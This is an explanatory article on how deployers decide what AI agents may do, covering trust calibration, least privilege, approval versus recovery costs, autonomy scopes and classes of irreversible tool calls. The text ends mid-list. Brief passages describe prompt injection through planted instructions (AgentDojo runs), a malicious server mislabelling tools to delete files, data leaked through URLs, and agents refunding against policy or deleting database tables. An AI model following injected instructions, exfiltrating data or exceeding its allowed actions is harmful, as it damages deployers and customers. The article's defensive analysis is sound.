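# Trust in autonomous AI agents: how audit, explanation and reversibility support decisions to deploy them

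## What it means to trust an AI agent with a task

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as changing a database record, running code or sending a message, to reach a goal that a person has set. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and handle routine office work. An agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and is responsible for what it does. The deployer must decide which actions the agent may take without a person approving each one, and that decision depends largely on how much the deployer trusts the agent.

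### Agents and tool calls

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has defined.

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. To move money or delete a file, the model has to write a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs in a fixed format. "Refund order 512" is an example. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes another request or stops. The tool call is the natural unit for the discussion that follows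 because a deployer can log it, hold it for approval or try to undo it.

An online retailer might give an agent the job of handling complaints about orders, with tools to read order records, issue refunds of up to $100, and email customers. A customer writes that the kettle in order 512 arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $40 and was delivered three days ago. It checks this against the returns policy in its instructions, issues a $40 refund and, once the payment system confirms, emails the customer. The agent has made three tool calls in a few seconds, and no employee has seen any of them.

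An agent's boundary is the set of actions, data and amounts that its deployer allows. The refund agent's boundary includes order records but not payroll, and refunds of up to $100. IMDA calls much the same thing the "action-space" and distinguishes it from autonomy, which is how far an agent can choose its own way to the goal. The refund agent might have wide discretion inside a narrow boundary, while an agent that follows a rigid script could have access to the company's whole bank account. If the $100 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the model may fail to follow it, whereas a refund tool that rejects larger amounts enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

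### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Chatbots make mistakes too, and their mistakes can cost money, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the refund and did not get it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

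The chatbot's false statement had no effect until Moffatt read it, believed it and paid for two flights, and Air Canada's staff could still review the application and reject it. If the refund agent misread its employer's policy in a similar way, it would send the money before anyone checked the decision, and it would probably do the same for the next customer who asked. According to DigitalToday, an IBM executive has described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, though the account doesn't name the company or give the sums.

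The difference between trusting an agent and trusting a chatbot is one of degree, since people sometimes paste a chatbot's faulty code into a working system without reading it. But an agent removes the step where a person would ordinarily have a chance to notice the mistake.

Trusting an AI agent with a task does not remove the deployer's responsibility. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. There seems to be little reason to treat a retailer more leniently when it has connected an agent to the payment system itself.

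### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust is the willingness to take that risk, which is different from taking it.

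Two of the distinctions they drew apply well to agents. The first is between trust and predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with it. An agent that refunds everyone who writes in capital letters is likewise predictable without being trustworthy. The second is between trust and cooperation under control. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish the colleague for mistreating her, which leaves her hardly vulnerable.

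The $100 limit reduces the amount of trust the retailer needs, since no single refund can cost more than that, but it gives the retailer no reason to think the agent is reliable. A record of 5,000 correct refunds is evidence that the agent deserves trust. Both make it easier to justify deploying the agent, and they are easy to confuse.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between people. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* extended the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a machine and not have time to switch it on, and a short-staffed retailer may use a refund agent it doesn't much trust. The number of companies that use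 agents is therefore a poor measure of how much companies trust them. Here, trust means the willingness to let an agent act where its mistakes would harm the deployer, because this willingness matters more to a deployer than the feeling of trust.

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in systems of AI agents, distinguishes "trust", a user's willingness to rely on a system, from "trustworthiness", which is whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve that trust. An impressive sales demonstration can increase a user's trust in an agent without making the agent more trustworthy.

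Mayer and colleagues argue that a person's trustworthiness depends chiefly on ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the one who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles which that person accepts). Benevolence is an odd criterion for software. Lee and See replaced the list with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A retailer could apply these criteria to its refund agent by asking how many of its past refunds were correct, whether it checks the order and the policy before it pays or is swayed by the tone of the complaint, and whether the vendor designed it to handle payments or only to answer questions.

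Trust may differ from task to task. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a gifted technical employee whom a manager would trust with analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found something similar with an AI agent. They had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5. For four of the tasks, such as finding a payment deadline in a folder or planning a two-day schedule, average ratings were 3.80 to 3.95 for trust and 2.40 to 2.85 for wanting the agent to ask before acting. For the fifth, writing and sending an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to be asked rose to 4.65. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, even though sending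 it was part of the task.

The students also rated the email as the least successful piece of work, at 3.70, so poorer quality may explain part of the fall in trust, though it explains less of the jump in their wish to give approval. In the task with the highest stakes, the agent had to pick out the final version of an assignment, and students trusted it almost as much as they did with the schedule. But the agent only named a file, and the student would still have had to hand it in. The students seem to have been more wary of the agent acting than of it giving advice. Twenty undergraduates with a test email account are thin evidence about companies, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Still, the result gives the retailer a reason not to assume that the refund tool is the dangerous one, since it can absorb a mistaken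 $40 refund but can't unsend an email.

### Calibrated trust

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, over-trust above it, and under-trust (which they call "distrust") below it.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted automation too much. When the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little, rejecting automated controllers and undermining their potential benefits. Under-trust is much harder to notice, because a grounded ship leads to an investigation, while a mill running slightly below its potential looks like any other.

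A single level of trust for a whole system is rarely calibrated, even when it is right on average. Suppose the refund agent gets 99 of every 100 simple returns right but only 80 of every 100 disputes over damaged goods, and that nine in ten of its cases are simple returns. Its overall accuracy is then about 97%. A retailer that relies on this figure will trust the agent slightly too little with returns and far too much with disputes. The retailer lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that follows the separate functions of a system. They add temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows changes over time. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the retailer rewrites its returns policy, last month's accuracy may be a poor predictor of this month's.

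Good calibration is not enough to decide what the agent should be allowed to do, because the same error rate can do little harm in one task and severe harm in another. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds of $40 a day and 1% of them are wrong, the retailer loses at most $400 a day, which it may well accept in exchange for speed. If the agent sends 1,000 emails a day and 1% of them contain another customer's home address, ten people a day receive information that nobody can take back. So the retailer needs to know both how often the agent errs and what can be done about an error afterwards.

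### What happened, why, and whether the deployer can put it right

Suppose the retailer finds that the customer with the cracked kettle received $40 twice. It needs an audit to establish which tool calls the agent made, when and with what amounts, and what the payment system returned. It also needs an explanation of why the agent paid twice, because each possible cause requires a different fix. The payment system may have been slow to confirm, leading the agent to try again. The customer may have written twice, and the agent may have treated the messages as two complaints. Or the customer's message may have contained text that the model took for an instruction. Whether the retailer can put the matter right depends on how reversible the action was. It can ask for the second $40 back or write it off, but it can't unsend the email announcing the refund.

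Bartoletti and Dawson, two executives at the technology company Wipro, propose a similar list in *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents*, a 2026 opinion article for the World Economic Forum that presents no data. They argue that to trust an AI system, people must understand what it knows, what it may do and what it actually did, and that designers should build in logging and oversight from the start. They also want people to be able to override an agent, which can change its next action, but they say little about how to repair what it has already done.

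The three kinds of answer partly depend on one another. The retailer can recover the second payment without learning why the agent made it, but the agent may then make the same mistake tomorrow. The retailer cannot explain or recover a payment it has not noticed. Although these steps come after the payment, the retailer's ability to take them affects the decision to deploy. A retailer that would notice a double refund by the same evening can use a less reliable agent than one that would find out when the accountants close the year.

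People use "audit" to mean both a record and an examination. An audit trail is a record from which someone can later reconstruct what an agent did. For the refund agent, it would be a log of every tool call, which software writes automatically as the agent works. An independent audit is an examination of the agent, its safeguards or its deployer by someone outside the team responsible. A reviewer might draw 200 refunds from the log, compare each with the returns policy, send the agent some deliberately awkward complaints and check that the refund tool refuses to issue $101. The examination depends heavily on the record, because a reviewer who relies on a log that omits failed tool calls may never learn that they occurred. Keeping a complete log also doesn't ensure that anyone will review it.

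## How organisations decide how much an agent may do

Deployers usually decide what an agent may do action by action, and they revise those decisions as evidence comes in. In McKinsey's podcast interview *Trust in the age of agents*, McKinsey partner Rich Isenberg calls agency "a transfer of decision rights". When a retailer connects an agent to its payment system, for example, the agent takes over choices that an employee used to make. Government agencies and cloud companies recommend roughly the same sequence for handing over such choices. The deployer lists what the agent could do, limits its access, tests it, releases it under supervision, and then widens or narrows its autonomy according to its record.

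### Listing the agent's possible actions

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They start from capabilities, meaning the actions that an agent can carry out by itself, because a list of tools describes these poorly. They point out that many different search tools do the same job, while a single tool for the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own.

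The refund agent has at least three of the capabilities on their list. Looking up an order is "file and data management", and paying a refund is a "business transaction". Emailing the customer is "official communication", which covers messages that formally represent an organisation to outsiders and are sent without a person checking them first. A retailer that thought of the email as just a notification might have missed this capability.

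Khoo and colleagues then consider how each capability could go wrong. The agent itself may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The deployer scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and sets a minimum score for each. Risks that reach both minimums need controls. In one of their two worked examples, 38 risks apply to an imaginary research agent that searches the web. Its owner sets the minimums at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks that need a total of 17 controls. The other example is an imaginary agent that writes and runs web apps. Of its 48 risks, 25 need controls, partly because its more cautious owner sets both minimums at 3.

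The scores are matters of judgement. Khoo and colleagues give the app-writing agent 4 out of 5 for the likelihood of deleting database tables because a similar product once did so, yet they call such failures relatively rare. A bigger problem is that a risk must meet minimum scores for both impact and likelihood, which can exclude severe risks that seem unlikely. The risk that an agent emails the whole customer list to a stranger might score 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and both imaginary owners would set it aside. A deployer could avoid this by requiring controls for every risk with the top impact score, however unlikely. Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to check their risks and controls against evidence.

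### Limiting access

The next step follows an old principle of computer security, least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access that its task requires. In its framework, IMDA tells developers to apply this principle to each agent's tools. An administrator can often set permissions for ordinary software once, but an agent's task may change from one minute to the next. Its permissions should therefore change too, and any extension should need explicit authorisation. While the refund agent handles order 512, it needs to read that order, refund the card that paid for it and write to that customer. It doesn't need to look up anyone else's address until the next complaint arrives. Isenberg similarly thinks that if two employees share an agent, one for sensitive data and the other for harmless data, its access should be temporary and depend on the use.

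Limits work best when they are enforced outside the agent, as with the refund tool that rejects amounts over $100. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a "security box" of fixed controls that determine which tools an agent can use, what operations it can perform and what data it can reach. AWS argues that nobody can get past these controls by manipulating the model. That seems right about the limits themselves, but a customer may still persuade the refund agent to pay an undeserved $90, which is within the limit.

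### Weighing errors against benefits

For each action that remains possible, the deployer has to decide whether the agent should take it alone. The following model is an illustration with invented figures:

Net value per action = B − p[(1 − dr)L + drc]

B is the benefit of one action and p is the probability that the action is wrong. The deployer notices an error in time with probability d, and recovery then works with probability r, so the deployer corrects an error with probability dr. The deployer loses only c, the cost of recovery, if the error is corrected, and L, the full loss, if it is not.

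Suppose each refund the agent handles saves the retailer $2 of an employee's time, and the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong. An uncorrected error costs $600 on average. At most $100 of that is the refund, and the rest is lost customers, staff time and the occasional legal claim like Moffatt's. Correcting an error costs $20.

If the retailer has no means of recovery, dr is zero and each action is worth $2 − 0.005 × $600, or −$1.00, even though the agent is right 99.5% of the time. If the retailer notices 90% of errors in time and can correct 80% of those, dr is 0.72. An error then costs 0.28 × $600 + 0.72 × $20, or $182.40 on average, and each action is worth about +$1.09 with no change in the agent's accuracy. Halving the error rate without any recovery would have raised the value only to +$0.50. The retailer breaks even when it can correct about 34% of all errors.

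The model also helps show when approval is worth its cost. Suppose an employee who approves each action costs $1 per action and stops 90% of errors. The 90% is probably generous, since people who approve one request after another tend to miss errors.

| | No recovery | Recovery (d = 0.9, r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | −$1.00 | +$1.09 |
| Employee approves each action | +$0.70 | +$0.91 |

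Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions costs slightly more than it saves when those actions can be reversed. If an action can't be undone, as with sending an email, the task may be worth giving to an agent only with approval. A retailer with these figures would let the agent pay refunds on its own but have someone approve its emails before they are sent.

### What an average leaves out

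The model treats errors as independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. At 1,000 refunds a day, an error rate of 0.5% means an average of five errors a day. An agent would have the same average if it made no mistakes for 199 days, then misread a new returns policy and got all 1,000 refunds wrong on the 200th. If each correction takes half an hour, correcting them all would take 500 hours, so r would no longer be 0.8. The uncorrected loss could reach $600,000. A thousand identical mistakes are easier to notice than five scattered ones, so d may rise. A limit on the day's total refunds would greatly reduce the possible loss, which the $100 limit on each refund does little to contain.

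Errors in different agents can also share a cause. Isenberg imagines three agents trained on the same data: one approves invoices, one manages cloud systems and one talks to customers. If an attacker corrupts that data, all three may fail at once. A deployer that worked out the value of each agent separately would miss this risk.

Very large losses pose a different problem, because they may be too rare to appear in the figures. Suppose that one error in 10,000 exposes the retailer's customer database and costs $5 million. At five errors a day, that would happen about once every five and a half years. It would lower the average value of an action by $2.50, from +$1.09 to −$1.41, yet the retailer's records might look excellent for years before the first such loss. And if a loss is big enough to close the company, later gains can't make up for it. In such cases, removing the access that makes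 the loss possible seems better than estimating its probability.

### Testing when the error rate is unknown

The deployer doesn't know p before release and has to estimate it by testing. A deployer that can recover from mistakes needs fewer tests before releasing an agent. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, an agent that completes n independent tests without an error has a true error rate below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Without recovery, the retailer breaks even at an error rate of 0.33%, so it needs about 900 tests in a row without an error. With recovery, it breaks even at about 1.1% and needs about 275.

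The rule assumes that the tests resemble the real work, and this assumption may be the weaker part of the argument. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey that the technology news site VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that, within the previous 12 months, at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The figure counts organisations, so a company with one bad release among a hundred counts as much as one where every release failed. It doesn't give a failure rate per agent, but it is a good reason to treat 3/n as optimistic.

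The principle of validated deployment also calls for stronger evidence as the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of its actions increase. The deployer sets criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing the agent. An agent that only tells customers whether a kettle is in stock can be approved on much weaker evidence than one that pays them. The deployer should also test the whole agent, including its tools, in a realistic copy of the environment where it will work, because a model that answers every question about the returns policy correctly may still pay a customer twice when the payment system is slow to confirm.

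### Release under supervision

Even a well-tested agent usually starts with little autonomy. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes four levels, or "scopes", and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

- In Scope 1 the agent reads two colleagues' calendars and suggests a time, and a person books the meeting.
- In Scope 2 it also offers to send the invitation, and does so once the person approves.
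- In Scope 3 a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval.
- In Scope 4 nobody asks. The agent finds in the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time for them.

AWS recommends "progressive autonomy deployment", starting in Scope 1 or 2 and moving up gradually as the organisation's confidence and security capabilities mature. Confidence is a doubtful guide because it can grow into over-trust simply because nothing has visibly gone wrong. A retailer would do better to set an error limit in advance. For example, it might let the agent pay refunds without approval after no more than three errors in 2,000 approved refunds, which would mean the true error rate was very probably below 0.4%.

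Supervision is useful for measurement as well as for safety. While employees approve each refund, every correction they make is a recorded error, and the retailer gets an estimate of p from real customers. When the approvals stop, the retailer no longer gets this estimate unless someone keeps checking a random sample. Errors that nobody notices also go unrecorded, which makes the agent look better than it is. AWS notes that people approve less as an agent moves up the scopes, but have more auditing to do and more complex controls to run.

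### Widening and narrowing autonomy

An organisation can give an agent more autonomy on some tasks before others. The refund agent handles simple returns far better than disputes over damaged goods, so the retailer could let it settle simple returns alone and still require approval for disputes. *Security Autonomy Matrix* proposes recording such decisions in a table, with a row for each workflow where mistakes would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The deployer sets autonomy separately for each kind of action, such as reading data, sending email or deleting records. The deployer also records who answers for the agent, when someone can approve or override it, what harm remains possible and which events should prompt a review of the decision. For the refund agent, those events would include a new underlying model and a new returns policy.

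Autonomy should be easier to take away than to grant. AWS recommends "graceful degradation", in which software restricts an agent when it behaves unusually or starts taking particularly risky actions. The restriction might mean more approvals, fewer permitted actions or a complete stop. If hourly refunds reached twice their usual level, for example, software could send every further refund to an employee until someone found the cause. A false alarm would mean a few hours of unnecessary approvals. AWS's *Build trust through identity, guardrails, and observability* recommends that a governance board approve changes to what agents can do, including any increase in autonomy.

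Isenberg suggests that company boards demand precise information on five points: a complete inventory of agents and their owners, how autonomy varies with risk, whether each agent has a verified identity and only the access it needs, whether the company can reconstruct the agent's decisions, and whether it has a real plan for reversing them. The last two bear directly on d and r, so a company that can't answer them has little basis for any figure in the right-hand column of the table above.

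### What deployers do

Surveys from 2025 suggest that most companies tightly limited what agents could do. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders that July. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% of them trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and a second Fortune article reported that only 6% fully trusted agents to run essential processes from end to end. The survey's sponsors, AWS and the automation company Workato, both sell products for building agents. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed more than 300 teams that had agents in real use. According to *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption due to reliability concerns* (2025), 68% of those agents took fewer than ten steps before they needed a person.

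*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

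Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the data by hand. When they tested Claude on other data, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations, and some customers may have had safeguards that Anthropic couldn't observe.

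The 0.8% is an average across the sample, and the share for a particular agent can be much higher. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may edit hundreds of files in one job, with each edit adding a reversible action to the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The refund agent makes three tool calls for each complaint, one of which sends such an email, so about a third of its actions are irreversible. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

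The same study covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

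That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Claude Code required approval by default, so some users may have been changing a setting they disliked, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have been keener from the start. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate doesn't show that users catch the errors that matter. Software is also unusually easy to test before anyone relies on it, so watching an agent is a more reasonable substitute for approving its actions than it would be with payments.

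Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would default to auto mode, in which a classifier checks tool calls. Auto mode remained optional on the Enterprise plan for large organisations, to give their administrators time to review the change. Figures collected after the change on how many people approve actions by hand will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

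VentureBeat's surveys seem to show the opposite. They asked about changes to production, meaning the live systems that customers and staff use. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed certain production changes based on automated tests, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August the share was 56%. According to Plumb, 32% already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

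The samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to a summary by Renascence. Even if both samples had been random, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about 12 points, but they were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August respondents made final purchasing decisions, but that doesn't explain the fall, because the share among those decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%. The July figure may have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times reported a share of about two-thirds in June, though possibly on a different base, and a fall from there to 56% could easily be chance.

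Companies also kept giving agents autonomy. In November 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said that their AI could act on its own. The findings from Anthropic and VentureBeat are compatible because they concern different points in the same process. A programmer who lets an agent edit files unattended can discard the edits before anyone else sees them, and her employer may still require a colleague to read the code before it reaches customers.

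## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Whether letting the refund agent act alone is worthwhile depends heavily on r, the chance that recovery works once the retailer notices an error. Because r varies by action, the retailer needs to classify each action before the tool call runs.

### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a shared vocabulary for such decisions. It has five classes, each with a default policy on how freely an agent may act.

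| Class | Meaning | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading an order | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a state the deployer accepts as equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can remove again, though traces may remain | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
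| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make it good | Emailing a customer | Never act alone |

A deployer may still authorise a particular R4 action. The policy stops the agent from taking one on its own.

R1 matters most for autonomy, because it is the only class in which an agent changes something without needing permission or a budget. A call belongs there only if it meets three conditions:

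- The deployer has a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made before the call.
- The actor can write that state back with the authority it already has, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may meet the condition about the record but not the other two. Suppose the refund agent overwrites a customer's delivery address and the log holds the old one. The agent may not have permission to restore it, and a courier may already have left with the parcel. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical changes to scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control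 are harder to undo.

One tool can do many things, so Waghmare and Sufi base the class on the details of each call. If a call has several effects, the least reversible one decides its class. A call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The rules that lower a class have to be narrow. For example, a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can trigger a function that changes something, so the word alone doesn't justify R0.

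A deployer can lower an action's class by changing the circumstances in which it runs. For example, a file edit may become R1 if the deployer saves a copy before every edit and software confirms that the copy exists before the call runs. No such step can lower the class of a disclosure. The classes assume that the tool works as requested, so they don't cover a refund tool that pays $400 when the agent asks for $40.

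### Classifying the refund agent's calls

Looking up an order is R0. The refund is at least R2, because the customer sees the money arrive. If the retailer would write off a mistaken $40 refund, the cost is known and limited, and the refund is R2. A pre-approved budget of, say, $2,000 a day would then let the agent pay refunds without asking. If the retailer would insist on getting the money back, it would need the customer's cooperation, which makes the refund R3.

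Banks have reason to be stricter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies payments and wire transfers as irreversible, but trades that the agent can still cancel as partially reversible. A retailer could create a similar chance to cancel by holding each refund for an hour before sending the money.

The email is R4 because an outside recipient still knows what it said even if the retailer deletes its own copy. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead treats a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction works if the email gave the wrong refund amount, but not if it disclosed another customer's address. The retailer must choose the class before it knows which mistake the agent will make, so R4 seems the better default. However, it would take a lot of staff time, because the agent ends every complaint with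 an email and a person would have to authorise each one.

Oddly, Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for notifications that are incidental to a change. If the payment system automatically sends a receipt with every refund, the refund can stay R2, even though the customer learns much the same thing as from the agent's email. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. The automatic receipt is safer in one respect, because it has fixed wording and goes to the address on the order, whereas the agent can get the wording or the address wrong. For simple returns, the retailer could remove the agent's email tool and rely on the receipt.

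### A registry of tools

Many agents reach their tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools using an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a registry that classifies 536 tools on 20 of these servers. They labelled 333 tools (62.1%) R0, 31 (5.8%) R1, 18 (3.4%) R2, 39 (7.3%) R3 and 115 (21.5%) R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything therefore do so irreversibly.

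This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, no matter how often agents use it.

MCP already lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no safety hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is harmless, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that software should assume the worst about a tool without hints and should not rely on hints from an untrusted server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files.

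Even accurate hints don't establish whether a call can be undone. For example, sending an email is irreversible even though it destroys nothing, while deleting a file is destructive but can be undone with a good backup.

To see how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the other tools, those that reach the outside world became R4, the remaining destructive ones became R3, and the rest became R1. No combination of hints produces R2. They could compare 481 tools, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of them, or 24.5%. The hints gave a stricter class than the registry for 85 tools and a laxer one for 33.

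For 61 tools, relying on the hints instead of the registry's labels would change whether the agent needs approval. It would add an approval requirement for 41 tools and remove one for 20. Ten of those 20 have read-only hints but an R4 label in the registry. The registry's labels are drafts, so some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the registry.

Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's tools, including every R1 and R2 tool, and found too little evidence to rate two of them. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and 6 were laxer. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings.

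The disagreement was mostly about the middle of the scale. Ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 labelled R1, R2 or R3. These middle classes make up a larger share of the sample than of the registry, so the overall match of 75 out of 148 understates agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives about 74%.

An R1 label lets an agent change things without asking, but only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that rating. In one case in the pair's recovery experiments, the documented undo for an R1 tool also didn't restore everything. A deployer should probably test an R1 label on its own systems before relying on it.

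### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then examined which calls would have been held for approval by a gate based on their classes. They used records of 2,158 runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. About half the runs were simulated customer-service conversations from the benchmark τ²-bench. The others came from AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text the agent reads.

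The gate asks for approval of any action rated R2 or higher. It also tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, a later call that could carry data to an outsider counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. The gate was compared with a simple rule that allows every read and asks for approval of every write.

The attacker achieved the planted goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the harm to a particular action. Their gate would have held that action for approval in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have sent only nine more approval requests than the simple rule (1,904 compared with 1,895), or about 1.6 per run for both.

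All 11 additional cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent that has read a company's private messages might request a page whose address contains their text, which the site's owner would then receive. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, their gate also held only 18 of the 29. So the improvement seems to come more from tracking possible leaks than from having five classes.

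The classes also saved no approvals in retail work, which most resembles the refund agent's. Across 456 retail conversations, the gate and the simple rule would each have required 776 approvals, presumably because nearly every change a retail agent makes is R2 or higher and the agent had no pre-approved budget in the replay. With a budget for small refunds, the number might have been much lower.

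Waghmare and Sufi say that the replay's result of 29 out of 29 is not evidence of a general 100% prevention rate. They also say that the results don't support their hypothesis that the gate would reduce approval requests in ordinary work. The study gives no estimate of harm prevented in real use, because a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether people would have approved the right calls.

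### Searching for a way back

Computer scientists studied reversible actions long before language models could use tools. In classical planning, a program works out a series of actions that leads to a goal. An action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that existed before it.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, developed related ideas. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) had a program learn a "reset policy", a way of returning to its starting point, so that it could avoid states from which it couldn't reliably return. Krakovna and colleagues penalised a program for side effects that cut it off from states it could otherwise have reached. Many such methods need labels for which states are safe, and *When to Ask for Help* describes a method meant to need fewer of them.

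*Learning to Undo* (2025) let a program step back whenever an action turned out much worse than expected. In a simple game about walking along a cliff, this reduced the number of falls by more than 99.8%. The game can return the player to the previous square at any time, but a payment system usually has no comparable way to undo a transaction.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, bring the planners' definition to tool calls. An expert first records how the effect of each tool could be reversed, and gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 for confidence. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse actions and scores each step:

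- If another tool exactly reverses the effect, the step scores its full weight.
- If the effect is reversible only under some condition, the step scores its weight when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
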